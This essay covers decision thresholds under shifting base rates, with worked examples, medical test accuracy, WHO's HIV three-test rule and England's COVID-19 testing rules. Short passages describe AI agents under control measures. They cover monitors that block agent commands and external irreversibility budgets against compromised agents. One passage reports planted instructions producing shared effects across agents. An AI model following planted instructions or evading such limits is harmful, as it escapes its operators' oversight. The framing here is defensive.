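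The example can also show how much reversibility is worth. Suppose the operator could act now, learn the base rate and then undo the action completely at a loss of k. After a shift, undoing the action would be better than letting it stand as long as k was below 2.45. Acting at once would then lose only 0.1k more, on average, than waiting would if the delay itself caused no loss. With a k of 0.5, the value of waiting drops from 0.24 to 0.05. If k is 2.45 or more, the operator would gain nothing by undoing the action, so it is irreversible in practice even though it could be undone.

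Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, extend the argument to sequences of decisions. They prove that if the expected gain from new information is at least as large as the loss from delay, it is optimal to deal first with the opportunities that are about to expire and leave the others open. In their simulated stock-ordering problem, the advantage of always postponing when possible disappeared as the surcharge on late orders rose.

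Common benchmarks for AI agents make delay look worse than it is. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that these benchmarks reward an agent for proceeding even when it lacks information or authorisation. They cite an analysis of graders for web-browsing agents, in which the graders gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

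### Limits of the argument

**Holding off can be irreversible too.** A missile-defence battery that holds its fire may not get another chance to intercept. Pindyck's 2001 model shows how irreversible losses from waiting can change the decision. In the model, a policy that ends emissions of a pollutant has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion, and the pollutant dissipates naturally at 2% a year. Waiting ten years to learn how harmful the pollution is saves $1.33 billion in expected costs and adds $1.24 billion in expected damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollutant dissipates at only 1% a year, the added damage is $1.49 billion and society should adopt the policy immediately. In Sunstein's terms, irreversibility can favour "act, then learn" as well as "wait and learn".

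*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that, for planning agents, the option to change course helps only if information arrives before the irreversible outcome and changes the best way to continue. If a wrong action in the example lost 1 instead of 9, the system should act above 50%. Both 95% and 66% exceed that threshold, so waiting to learn the base rate would be worth nothing. Imperfect information lowers the value of waiting, which falls from 0.24 to 0.15 if monitoring catches 80% of shifts and raises a false alarm in 10% of stable periods. Holding back doubtful cases can also cut off the system's information if nobody later finds out what those cases were.

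**An analyst can count irreversibility twice.** Suppose a wrong action loses 6, but an authority enters 9 "because it is irreversible" and then adds the value of waiting. That value comes out at 0.24 instead of the correct 0.14, so the system will wait in some cases where it should act. C_FA should include the harm that lasts because nobody can end it, but the lost chance to use later information should enter only through the comparison with waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, warns against adding this value as a separate item. This value measures the gain from a better way of deciding, and an analyst who compares acting now with waiting has already included it.

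The value of keeping a decision open matters much more in some cases than in others. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered far less than ordinary questions of valuation. In a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, it made up more than three quarters of what they would pay for cleaner water.

The result above also concerns yes-or-no decisions, and it is less general when the decision is how much to do. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that people's preferences must belong to a restricted class for the prospect of learning to make them more cautious whatever the information.

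### Which direction of shift is dangerous

In the worked example, the danger was a falling base rate, because a flag triggered the irreversible step. In many systems, the irreversible step happens when there is no flag. For example, a monitor that checks an AI agent's commands blocks the ones it flags and lets the rest run. The agent can resubmit a blocked command after a review, but nobody may be able to undo one that has run. The irreversible decision is to clear a command, so the danger is a rising base rate of harmful commands.

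The earlier numbers apply in reverse. If running a harmless command gains 1 and running a harmful one loses 9, the monitor should clear a command only when it is less than 10% likely to be harmful. A command with a 5% chance of being harmful passes, but if the odds of harm rise tenfold, that chance becomes about 34%, which is above the threshold. In either design, the operator has to check whether cases in which the irreversible step would be a mistake have become more common.

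When flags trigger the action, a fall in the base rate barely changes the number of wrongful actions, so the system does about as much harm as before but loses the benefit that justified it. When clearances let the action through, a rise in the base rate increases the harm, because the number of targets that get through grows in proportion to the base rate.

Some systems, such as missile defence, have no safe direction, because both errors are final.

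### Many actions in one operation

If each action has a probability ε of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n actions is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

With an ε of 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 actions, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

This doesn't always count against acting. If losses simply add up, gains do too, so an action worth taking once is still worth taking many times. But an error rate that is tolerable for one action is too high for the whole operation when a single mistake could end it, or when the organisation can't survive more than a certain total loss. Early mistakes can also make later ones harder to correct, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe as a particular problem for agents that work in many steps.

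When flags trigger the action, ε is one minus the PPV, so it changes with the base rate. A tenfold fall in the odds raises an ε of 0.1% to about 1%, and the chance of at least one mistake in 100 actions goes from 9.5% to 63%. (The system also acts about a tenth as often, so those 100 actions take roughly ten times as long.)

The errors are not independent, because all the cases share one base rate. Suppose the system acts on 100 cases like the one in the worked example. The average error probability is 8%, so the expected number of wrong actions is 8, but there is a 90% chance that about 5 will be wrong and a 10% chance that about 34 will be. If the errors were independent, 34 would be practically impossible. But the operator needs to learn the base rate only once to settle all 100 cases. That information is worth about 24 instead of 0.24, so a pause that isn't justified for one case may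 be justified for the whole queue.

### A budget for irreversible effects

Two proposals from 2026 would directly limit the total irreversibility of an agent's actions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a framework for controlling military AI agents, addresses the concern that minor, individually authorised actions can add up to something irreversible. Each use of a tool gets a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible. The agent adds up its scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, it must pause until a human authorises it to continue. It must also show how much of that limit its planned actions would use.

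Agents in a group also share a budget. In Sahoo's illustrative mission, each of eight drones has a budget of 5, but the group's budget is only 25, so the group would have to stop before all the drones had used up their own budgets.

The scores reflect how hard an effect is to undo, how much it affects and how urgent a reversal would be, but not the probability that the action is wrong. After a fall in the base rate, each action would therefore use no more of the agent's budget than before, even though it was more likely to be a mistake. Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measures still need calibration.

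In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) assign each action a pessimistic estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery. The real loss should exceed this estimate only 5% of the time. Software outside the agent sets the estimate, so a compromised agent can't label a nonrefundable payment as refundable. The software adds up these estimates and blocks any action that would take the total over the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider a simple sum adequate for a few closely supervised agents but not for large fleets.

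They tested this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, checks on individual orders approved everything, and losses averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, losses reached 48 times the limit. The budget kept losses to about half the limit at every fleet size, but let through only 14% of the orders in the burst. A circuit breaker that halted the fleet once observed losses reached the limit worked nearly as well if it detected losses instantly. With a delay as long as the burst, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

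The size of these effects depends on parameters that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose, but records of real agents support the assumption of shared triggers. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them produced the same external effect.

How to set the charges remains unsolved. In one test, the price alert also reduced the share of each purchase that the company could recover, from 75% to 25% on average. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, even though the account showed the fleet safely within it. Raising the charges after detecting the change helped only if detection was almost immediate. With a lag of a tenth of the burst, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and with a lag of a fifth, the detector did not help.

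## When the test changes along with the base rate

The corrections so far change the prior odds but keep the test's measured error rates. This is right only if both targets and non-targets still look the way they did when those rates were measured. Often one or the other has changed, and the correct response may then be the opposite of what the base rate alone would suggest.

### Five kinds of change

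Let y be a case's class, target or non-target, and x the evidence the system sees. P(y) is then the base rate, and P(x|y) is the distribution of the evidence within each class. In a prevalence shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this prior probability shift and list "label shift" and "target shift" among its other names. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of diagnosing patients from their symptoms while some diseases become more common. A disease causes the same symptoms however many people have it, so the operator needs only Elkan's correction for a changed base rate.

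In a case-mix shift, P(x|y) changes because a class now contains a different mixture of cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Almost everyone there is either well into a pregnancy or a friend or relative who is very unlikely to be pregnant, so the test looks better than it would in the wider community, where some women are only days pregnant. After such a shift, the error rates need to be measured again on the new mixture. If the system can recognise the subtypes, it may be enough to keep separate error rates for each and reweight them. González and colleagues make this point about plankton surveys that count broad groups. When one species in a group multiplies, the whole group looks different, but if the survey counted each species separately,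 the change would be only a prevalence shift.

The relation between evidence and outcome can also change. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes two dementia prediction models developed on data from younger people than those in a later study. Body mass index and cholesterol relate to dementia differently at different ages. The models underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, even after researchers refitted the intercept. Refitting the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the prevalence correction does, so it can't fix errors in opposite directions, and these models needed new coefficients.

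Sometimes only the labels change. Pathologists now grade prostate cancer in a way that classes more of it as high-grade, which may be one reason an older risk calculator came to underestimate risk. The apparent base rate rises even if the patients are no sicker. Before correcting anything, the operator has to decide which definition the harms assigned to each kind of error refer to, then relabel the test cases under that definition and measure again.

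Finally, an adversary can change the evidence, for example by altering an image in a way that people don't notice but that makes a classifier misread it. Sensitivity measured on unaltered images is then a poor guide to how well the classifier detects altered ones, and knowing the new base rate doesn't help. Moving the cut-off may not help for long either, because the adversary can adjust the next image to the new cut-off. The system needs evidence that is harder to fake, and its testers need to let attackers adapt to the defence.

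### Which quantities carry over

Simple recalibration assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new conditions. If the cut-off will move, this must hold at every cut-off in the range. Most methods that estimate a new base rate from the system's own outputs need the same assumption, which González and colleagues call difficult to fulfil or verify in practice.

The direction of causation suggests when to expect the test to change with the base rate. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of a program that reads handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. How people draw a 7 doesn't depend on how often they need one, so P(x|y), the probability of the image given the digit, should stay the same when P(y) changes. If the evidence instead causes the outcome, the stable quantity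 is P(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the evidence.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, applies this to medicine. Diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects, so sensitivity and specificity should carry over between settings while calibration does not. Prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, and there it is calibration that should carry over. If a third factor drives both, neither does. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, and the strength of that link depends on how many people smoke. (van Amsterdam uses "case-mix" for any change in the distribution of the cause, so the term there includes what is here called a prevalence shift.)

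The prevalence correction can therefore do harm when a model predicts an effect from its causes. Suppose a model correctly gives high-risk patients a 30% chance of a heart attack and everyone else 5%. With 20% of patients at high risk, the base rate is 10%. If an older population arrives, with 60% at high risk, the base rate rises to 20%, but the model's probabilities are still correct. An operator who multiplied the odds by 2.25 to allow for the new base rate would raise the 30% to 49%, and might start treating patients who should be left alone.

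The evidence for this pattern is thin for diagnostic models. van Amsterdam checked it against 1,170 published re-tests of cardiovascular models and found that the AUC of prognostic models varied more between settings than that of diagnostic models, but only 16 of the re-tests concerned diagnostic models. van Amsterdam also points out that if discrimination and calibration both stay the same at every site in an approval test, the sites were probably too similar for the test to be informative. It is more reassuring when one of them changes and the other stays the same.

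### Sensitivity and specificity in medical studies

Medical tests are a good way to check the assumption, because researchers have evaluated many of them repeatedly in settings where disease prevalence differed widely. Leeflang and colleagues (2013) reanalysed 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. For each meta-analysis, they fitted a bivariate random-effects model, which estimates sensitivity and specificity jointly and allows for real differences between studies, with prevalence as an explanatory variable. They worked on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds.

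Prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity, specificity or both in 8 of the 23 meta-analyses. Between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity differed by up to 40 percentage points. On average, specificity was 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points lower for each extra percentage point of prevalence, depending on how high it was to begin with. Sensitivity showed no overall trend.

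Murad and colleagues (2023) had far more data, 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They ranked the studies in each meta-analysis by prevalence, divided them into quarters and fitted a mixed-effects model that adjusted for the kind of test, the condition, the setting and the risk of bias. Compared with the lowest quarter, the odds that a test would detect a true case were 1.47 times as high in the top quarter (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.58). The odds that it would correctly give a healthy person a negative result were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). The results for the two middle quarters fell in between, in order of prevalence.

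For a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence, those ratios imply about 93% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence. The false-positive rate nearly doubles, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 9 to about 4.9. If the pattern holds for a given system, the PPV rises less when targets become more common, and falls less when they become rarer, than Bayes' theorem predicts with fixed sensitivity and specificity.

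The error can be large. In one of the meta-analyses that Leeflang and colleagues used, on CT scans for blood clots in the lung, prevalence ranged from 25% to 82%. In their model, sensitivity was 69% and specificity was 97% at the lowest prevalence, compared with 98% and 58% at the highest. If a hospital used the high-prevalence figures to recalculate the PPV for a prevalence of 25%, it would get 44%. The low-prevalence figures give the correct PPV of 88%.

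Test accuracy is linked to prevalence, but prevalence itself isn't thought to change it. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain most of the link by the spectrum effect, the tendency of a test to perform differently on different kinds of patients. Many diseases are the upper end of a continuum. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, and a slightly inaccurate measurement is most likely to misclassify people close to that line. If the whole population's glucose rises, more people have diabetes, and more of the people without it are near the line. Specificity then changes along with prevalence, and prevalence can hardly shift alone. In one simulation of this kind by Usher-Smith and colleagues, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and likelihood ratios tenfold.

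A test's measured sensitivity and specificity also depend on which patients a study includes. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when researchers compare infected hospital patients with orthopaedic patients. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% infection rate would expect a PPV of 78% based on the hospital study, but 50% based on the population study.

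Another possible explanation is that the people reading the results move their own cut-off. A radiologist who expects more disease may call a doubtful scan positive more readily, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Murad and colleagues found this pattern, which is also what applying the least-cost rule would produce. An operator who then lowers the threshold because targets are more common would make the same correction twice.

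A published letter, *Why sensitivity and specificity were 'associated with' prevalence*, objects to these findings because the 6,909 studies cover different tests for different conditions, and a study of lung clots has no logical link to one of stomach infections. This objection has limited force because Murad and colleagues ranked prevalence within each meta-analysis. The letter also notes that low-prevalence settings require very high specificity, so the tests and cut-offs used there may not be a random selection.

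The more serious reply is that an imperfect reference test can make a test's accuracy appear to vary with prevalence when it doesn't. *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) simulated 10,000 studies of a test whose sensitivity and specificity were always 90%, at prevalences from 10% to 90%. Accuracy measured against patients' true conditions had no relation to prevalence, but when it was measured against an imperfect reference test, the correlation with prevalence was around 0.86 for sensitivity and between −0.94 and −0.98 for specificity.

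If a reference test has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, then at a prevalence of 90%, about two thirds of the patients who test negative are actually ill. A new test whose errors are independent of the reference test's correctly flags most of them, but each one counts as a false positive in the study. The new test's measured specificity is therefore 38%, compared with 88% at a prevalence of 10%, though the test hasn't changed.

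Lu and colleagues also simulated a factor that affects both prevalence and accuracy. HIV, for example, makes children more likely to catch tuberculosis and weakens the immune response that the tuberculin skin test detects. With such a factor, prevalence and accuracy were correlated even when the reference standard was perfect. Statistical models that treat the true condition as unobserved, combined with separate analyses of each subgroup, removed the correlation in all their simulations. But the researchers mostly simulated one bias at a time and knew its structure, and they acknowledge that real studies may combine several.

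They conclude that prevalence is associated with the estimates of accuracy rather than with accuracy itself. This seems right for errors in the reference test. It is less reassuring for factors like HIV, because the skin test really will miss more tuberculosis in a clinic where more children have HIV. The association disappears only if the operator knows which patients have HIV and has measured the error rates for each group. And if the reference test was the problem, the published error rates were wrong to start with. Either way, an operator cannot safely put a new base rate into the formula alongside one pair of published figures.

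No general adjustment is available either. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared primary with specialist care and found no pattern that applied to all tests. Leeflang and colleagues advise using studies whose prevalence is close to one's own, because their mix of patients is more likely to be similar.

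### The same rise in alerts, with opposite corrections

Suppose a port and an airport both use the detector from the earlier examples to pick out parcels for destruction, with the same nine-to-one costs and a 10% base rate. Harmless parcels score 0 on average and targets score 3. The best cut-off, just under 3, produces about 5,300 alerts per 100,000 parcels, 97% of them real. Then alerts at both places rise to about 7,800 per 100,000.

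At the port, the base rate has risen to 15%. The required likelihood ratio falls from 81 to 51, so the cut-off should come down to 2.81. At the airport, the base rate is still 10%, but harmless parcels have come to resemble targets, perhaps because of new packaging, and their average score is now 1.08. The required likelihood ratio is still 81, but a given high score is now weaker evidence, so the cut-off should rise to 4.33.

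The table gives the total cost per 100,000 parcels, counting a miss as 1 and a wrongful action as 9.

| | Port: targets more common | Airport: harmless parcels look like targets |
|---|---|---|
| Old cut-off kept | 8,400 | 28,900 |
| Cut-off lowered to 2.81 | 8,300 | 38,100 |
| Cut-off raised to 4.33 | 13,600 | 9,500 |
| System switched off | 15,000 | 10,000 |

Some of these mistakes are much worse than others. Lowering the cut-off reduces the port's losses very little, but at the airport it leads to almost four times the losses of switching the system off. An operator who can't tell which situation applies and must choose one of the three cut-offs should lower it only if at least 98% sure that targets have become more common. Raising it is best once the chance of look-alikes exceeds about 21%. These figures assume that a wrongful action is nine times as bad as a miss, but the imbalance will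 be similar in any system whose wrongful actions are much worse than its misses.

Opening a few flagged parcels can separate the two cases, even though the number of alerts can't. At the port, 98% of alerts are real, compared with only 66% at the airport. Ten random alerts would all be real about 85% of the time at the port and less than 2% of the time at the airport.

Hospitals faced a version of this problem in 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

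Part of the rise came from a 35% fall in the number of patients, as hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. If none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, the fall alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts to about 14%. But the number of alerts also grew by 43%. The remaining patients were sicker, so sepsis may well have been more common among them. COVID-19 may also have made patients without sepsis look as if they had it. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data can't show how much each contributed.

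The definition of a correct alert was also uncertain. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive coronavirus test at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert for one of those patients is correct if viral sepsis counts as sepsis, but it may be of little use to staff whose procedures assume a bacterial infection. The epidemic may therefore have changed the base rate, the case mix and the meaning of the sepsis label within a few weeks.

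### Looking for the cause before correcting

When a model's probabilities no longer match outcomes, developers often adjust the model until they do. Swaminathan and colleagues call this "reflexive recalibration" if nobody has asked why the mismatch arose. They cite the Framingham model of heart-disease risk, which researchers built on a mostly white population and later recalibrated for several other groups without discussing why it had failed in those groups.

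Their main argument is a thought experiment in which Hospital A develops a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model's probabilities inaccurate and recalibrates it, but the errors arise because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If both methods are common, each hospital should choose the version that fits its own method. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original model is the better one even at Hospital B.

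Knowing the cause can also help in places that have no data yet. About 5,000 US hospitals have intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds, and Swaminathan and colleagues consider it impractical to validate a sepsis model at each one. Any hospital can apply a finding such as "this model underestimates risk where pathologists use the newer grading" if it knows how its pathologists grade.

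Even with perfect data, refitting the intercept wouldn't fix the airport's system. Suppose the operator learns whether each parcel is a target and refits the intercept until the average predicted probability is the correct 10%. The look-alikes have also made the score less informative, which a new intercept can't repair, so a parcel with a recalibrated probability of 90% is really only about 72% likely to be a target. Acting above 90% would lead to a loss of about 11,200 per 100,000 parcels, which is much better than 28,900 but still worse than switching the system off.

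Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration itself. They accept that finding the cause takes expertise and data that may not be available, but argue that even a partial explanation leads to better adjustments. The difficulty is greater for a system in operation, because cases keep arriving during the investigation. A hospital can keep using a slightly miscalibrated risk score for a month without much harm. But the airport would destroy more than 2,600 harmless parcels out of every 100,000 in the meantime, so it should hold flagged parcels until someone has opened enough of them to know which way to move the cut-off.

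## Medical testing: adding tests as the disease becomes rarer

In at least two well-documented cases, public health authorities changed a decision rule because the base rate had shifted. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked countries to require a third test before diagnosing HIV. England dropped, restored and then dropped again a laboratory check on rapid tests for COVID-19.

### Why HIV became rarer among the people tested

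Most African countries diagnose HIV with rapid tests, which react to antibodies in a small blood sample. A false diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong antiretroviral treatment, so WHO requires a positive predictive value (PPV) of at least 99%. From 1997, it recommended diagnosing HIV after two consecutive reactive tests where at least 5% of people had the virus, and after three where prevalence was lower (Fonner, Sands and colleagues, 2020, *Country adherence to WHO recommendations to improve the quality of HIV diagnosis*).

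The 5% threshold follows roughly from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) set minimums of 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, at which a reactive result has a likelihood ratio of 49.5. If the tests' errors are independent, two reactive results multiply the prior odds by about 2,450, which is enough for a 99% PPV down to a base rate of about 4%. A third reactive result extends the range to just under 0.1%.

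Treatment then changed the base rate. According to WHO (2019), adult HIV prevalence in eastern and southern Africa fell only from 7.1% to 7.0% between 2010 and 2018, because treated people live longer. But the share of adults with undiagnosed HIV fell from 2.8% to 1.0%. People already on treatment have little reason to take a test, so positivity (the share of people tested who test positive) fell too. By 2018 it was close to or below 5% even in countries where a fifth of adults had HIV.

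In November 2019, WHO urged countries to move to three HIV tests as their positivity fell below 5%, and said that those still above 5% could keep using two for the time being. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) says more simply that every country should use three, whatever its prevalence.

### Three reactive tests in a row

The three tests must be different products. The first should be the most sensitive, and the other two should be more specific. WHO sets out the sequence as follows:

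1. Everyone takes the first test. A non-reactive result means a negative diagnosis.
2. Anyone who reacts takes the second test.
3. Anyone who reacts to both takes the third. If that is reactive too, the diagnosis is positive. If not, the result is inconclusive and the person returns in 14 days.
4. Anyone who reacts to the first test but not the second repeats the first. A non-reactive repeat means a negative diagnosis, and a reactive one means an inconclusive result and a return visit in 14 days.

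At the return visit the whole sequence starts again. Someone whose result is still inconclusive normally counts as negative.

WHO published modelled results for both strategies, per 100,000 people tested. The last column is the increase in total testing cost from adding the third test, calculated from WHO's cost figures. (WHO's text puts the increase at 2.5% for a positivity of 5%, but the figures in its table give 3.1%.)

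| Positivity | False positives, two tests | False positives, three tests | PPV, two tests | PPV, three tests | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.1 | 0.86 | 99.6% | >99.9% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 45.4 | 0.91 | 99.1% | >99.9% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 47.4 | 0.95 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 47.6 | 0.95 | 91.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

When prevalence falls from 10% to 0.5%, the number of false diagnoses after two tests hardly changes, but the number of correct ones falls about twentyfold. The prior odds fall by a factor of 22, and a third positive result multiplies the odds by almost 50, so three tests at 0.5% give a slightly higher PPV than two did at 10%.

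Adding a third test costs little because only people who have already had two reactive results take it, and there are fewer of them as the disease becomes rarer. Preventing one false diagnosis costs about $570 in extra testing at 10% positivity and about $8 at 0.5%.

At 10% positivity, the third test prevents 42 false diagnoses per 100,000 people tested but misses 20 more infections, so the old two-test rule was defensible there. At 0.5%, it prevents 47 false diagnoses and misses one more infection. It also increases inconclusive results, from 55 to 170 at 10% positivity and from 40 to 83 at 0.5%.

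Most people with conflicting results can come back in two weeks, so withholding a diagnosis usually means a short delay rather than an untreated infection. This makes it reasonable to require much stronger evidence before diagnosing them. If they couldn't come back, a 99% threshold would normally imply that a false diagnosis is 99 times as bad as a missed one, which seems strange for a disease that is fatal without treatment.

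How the results are combined matters as much as the number of tests. Some countries used the third test as a tiebreaker, so a person who tested positive on the first and third tests but not the second was diagnosed as infected. With independent tests of 98% specificity, this rule wrongly diagnoses about 79 of every 100,000 uninfected people. Requiring positive results on all three tests lowers that to 0.8 per 100,000. WHO advises against tiebreakers and cites a study in which they accounted for 123 of 129 false positives.

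### Watching the wrong base rate

National prevalence counts everyone with HIV, including people on treatment who seldom need a diagnosis. WHO therefore recommends looking at treatment-adjusted prevalence. If H is the number of adults with HIV, A the number of those on treatment and P the adult population, this is

(H − A) / (P − A)

In the Kenyan province of Nyanza, more than 12% of adults had HIV in 2019, but the adjusted prevalence was 3% to 3.5%, depending on which of two sets of figures in the guidelines is used. The old rule would have called for two tests based on the overall prevalence and three based on the adjusted prevalence.

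The gap was even wider in Malawi, where WHO projected that adult prevalence would be 8.4% in 2025 but positivity only 1.5%. At 8.4%, two tests would have a PPV of about 99.5%, so an official who followed prevalence would have seen no reason to add a third test. At 1.5%, the projected PPV was below 97% with two tests and more than 99.9% with three.

Even positivity overstated the relevant base rate, which is the rate among people whose treatment depends on the result. Almost half of the apparently new positive results in Malawi came from people who already knew they had HIV and were testing again. Without them, the projected rate of new diagnoses, which put people on treatment for the first time, was 0.5% for 2025. At that rate, two tests have a PPV of only about 91%.

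Malawi began moving to three tests in 2019. The projected extra cost was under 2% that year and about 0.6% in 2025. WHO reports that a later analysis led by Malawi's health ministry found that the change saved at least 371 people in selected facilities from a false diagnosis and unnecessary lifelong treatment in 2023.

### What happened outside the model

The modelled figures assume that each test just meets the minimum standard, that errors are independent and that staff make no mistakes. Surveys suggest that real error rates vary widely.

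WHO reports that two tests had a PPV of 94% in a Nigerian household survey with a prevalence of 1.4%. The model would predict about 97%. Mpamugo, Iriemenam and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons learnt from assessing and improving accuracy and positive predictive value* that the first and second tests in Nigeria's 2018 survey agreed only 56.6% of the time in the field. They took this as a sign that the testing might be performing poorly, but low agreement is normal when a disease is rare. Only people who react to the first test take the second, and at 1.4% prevalence a first test with 98% specificity would produce more false reactions than true ones, so agreement would be about 42%. More troublingly, they also found that the same sequence of tests was more accurate in the national reference laboratory than in the field.

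Patel, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of national HIV testing algorithms in 14 Population-based HIV Impact Assessment surveys*, checked positive diagnoses against a more specific laboratory test. In the ten countries that used two tests without a tiebreaker, 99.4% of diagnoses were correct, which is above WHO's minimum. They conclude that two tests can be highly accurate if staff follow strict quality standards.

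Two countries did much worse than the average, with a PPV of 95.1% in Côte d'Ivoire and 96.5% in Malawi. These percentages imply that about 97 of the 104 false diagnoses came from those two countries. In Malawi, roughly one uninfected adult in 200 got a false diagnosis, ten times the rate in WHO's model. In the other eight countries together, the rate was about one in 20,000.

With Malawi's false-positive rate, two tests would reach a 99% PPV only if a third of those tested had HIV. With the rate in the other eight countries, they would reach it at a prevalence of 0.5%. No single prevalence line could have suited all ten countries. Malawi ran its survey in 2015–2016, when about 12% of participants tested positive, so under the old rule it had no reason to use a third test. The 2025 projection may also have been optimistic. If the survey's false-positive rate had persisted, the PPV of two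 tests at 1.5% positivity would have been about 75%. (These surveys also included people already on treatment, so the same error rates would give a lower PPV in clinics.)

Shared false reactions and staff mistakes can both produce error rates like Malawi's. Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests go wrong for different reasons. Suppose 2% of uninfected people react to the first test, and one in twenty of those has an antibody that triggers all three tests. At 1% positivity, about 99 of every 100,000 people tested would be falsely diagnosed, and the PPV of three tests would be 91% instead of 99.9%. Adding a fourth test that reacts to the same antibody would not reduce the number of false diagnoses.

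WHO therefore tells countries to run a verification study before choosing their three products, and to pick the combination with the fewest shared false reactions. *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests* describes such a study in Cameroon, where 2.7% of people have HIV.

### A fresh sample before lifelong treatment

Using three different test products doesn't prevent errors from a mislabelled sample, because all three would correctly detect HIV in another person's sample. WHO therefore advises a separate round of testing before treatment begins, using a new sample and the same sequence of tests. It says a different health worker must do the retesting, ideally at another site and with kits from different batches.

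The timing matters because a false diagnosis is harder to detect once treatment starts. Successful treatment suppresses the virus until tests for it come back negative, so those tests can't distinguish a treated patient from a healthy person taking the same drugs. Most antibody tests still work during treatment, but they can miss infections in people who started treatment very early. Doctors who suspect a false diagnosis may have to interrupt treatment to find out. Patients can stop taking the pills at any time, but those who were misdiagnosed won't know to stop until someone discovers the error.

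Fonner and colleagues found that only 22 of the 72 national policies with enough information recommended retesting before treatment.

WHO does not appear to have changed its three-test advice since. WHO's *Guidelines on lenacapavir for HIV prevention and testing strategies* (2025) allow rapid tests for people starting long-acting preventive injections, and allow countries to use their standard national sequence for this. WHO's January 2026 update covered treatment, mother-to-child transmission and tuberculosis. Its *Consolidated HIV guidelines* (2026), published in July, combine service-delivery recommendations issued between 2013 and 2025.

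### England's confirmatory PCR

England changed its COVID-19 testing rules as the base rate of infection rose and fell. Millions of people without symptoms took lateral flow tests, which give a result at home in 30 minutes. At first, anyone who tested positive also had to take a PCR test, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. The government paused this requirement in January 2021, when infections were high, and restored it in March after they had fallen. The UK Health Security Agency's post *COVID-19* (2021) explains that a positive rapid test was very likely to be correct during the winter peak, but that false positives became a larger concern at low prevalence. England paused the requirement again on 11 January 2022, when infections were at record levels.

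UKHSA's *Confirmatory PCR tests to be temporarily suspended for positive lateral flow test* (2022) reports that the rapid test's specificity was at least 99.97%, and that over 97% of positives are likely to be true if prevalence is above 2%. For that to hold at 2%, sensitivity must be at least about 48%, so the table assumes 50%, with 80% for comparison. The last column instead assumes 1 false positive per 1,000 tests, the upper limit given in a weaker statement from March 2021.

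| Prevalence | PPV at 50% sensitivity, 99.97% specificity | PPV at 80% sensitivity, 99.97% specificity | PPV at 50% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 2% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 1% | 94% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 89% | 93% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 73% | 33% |

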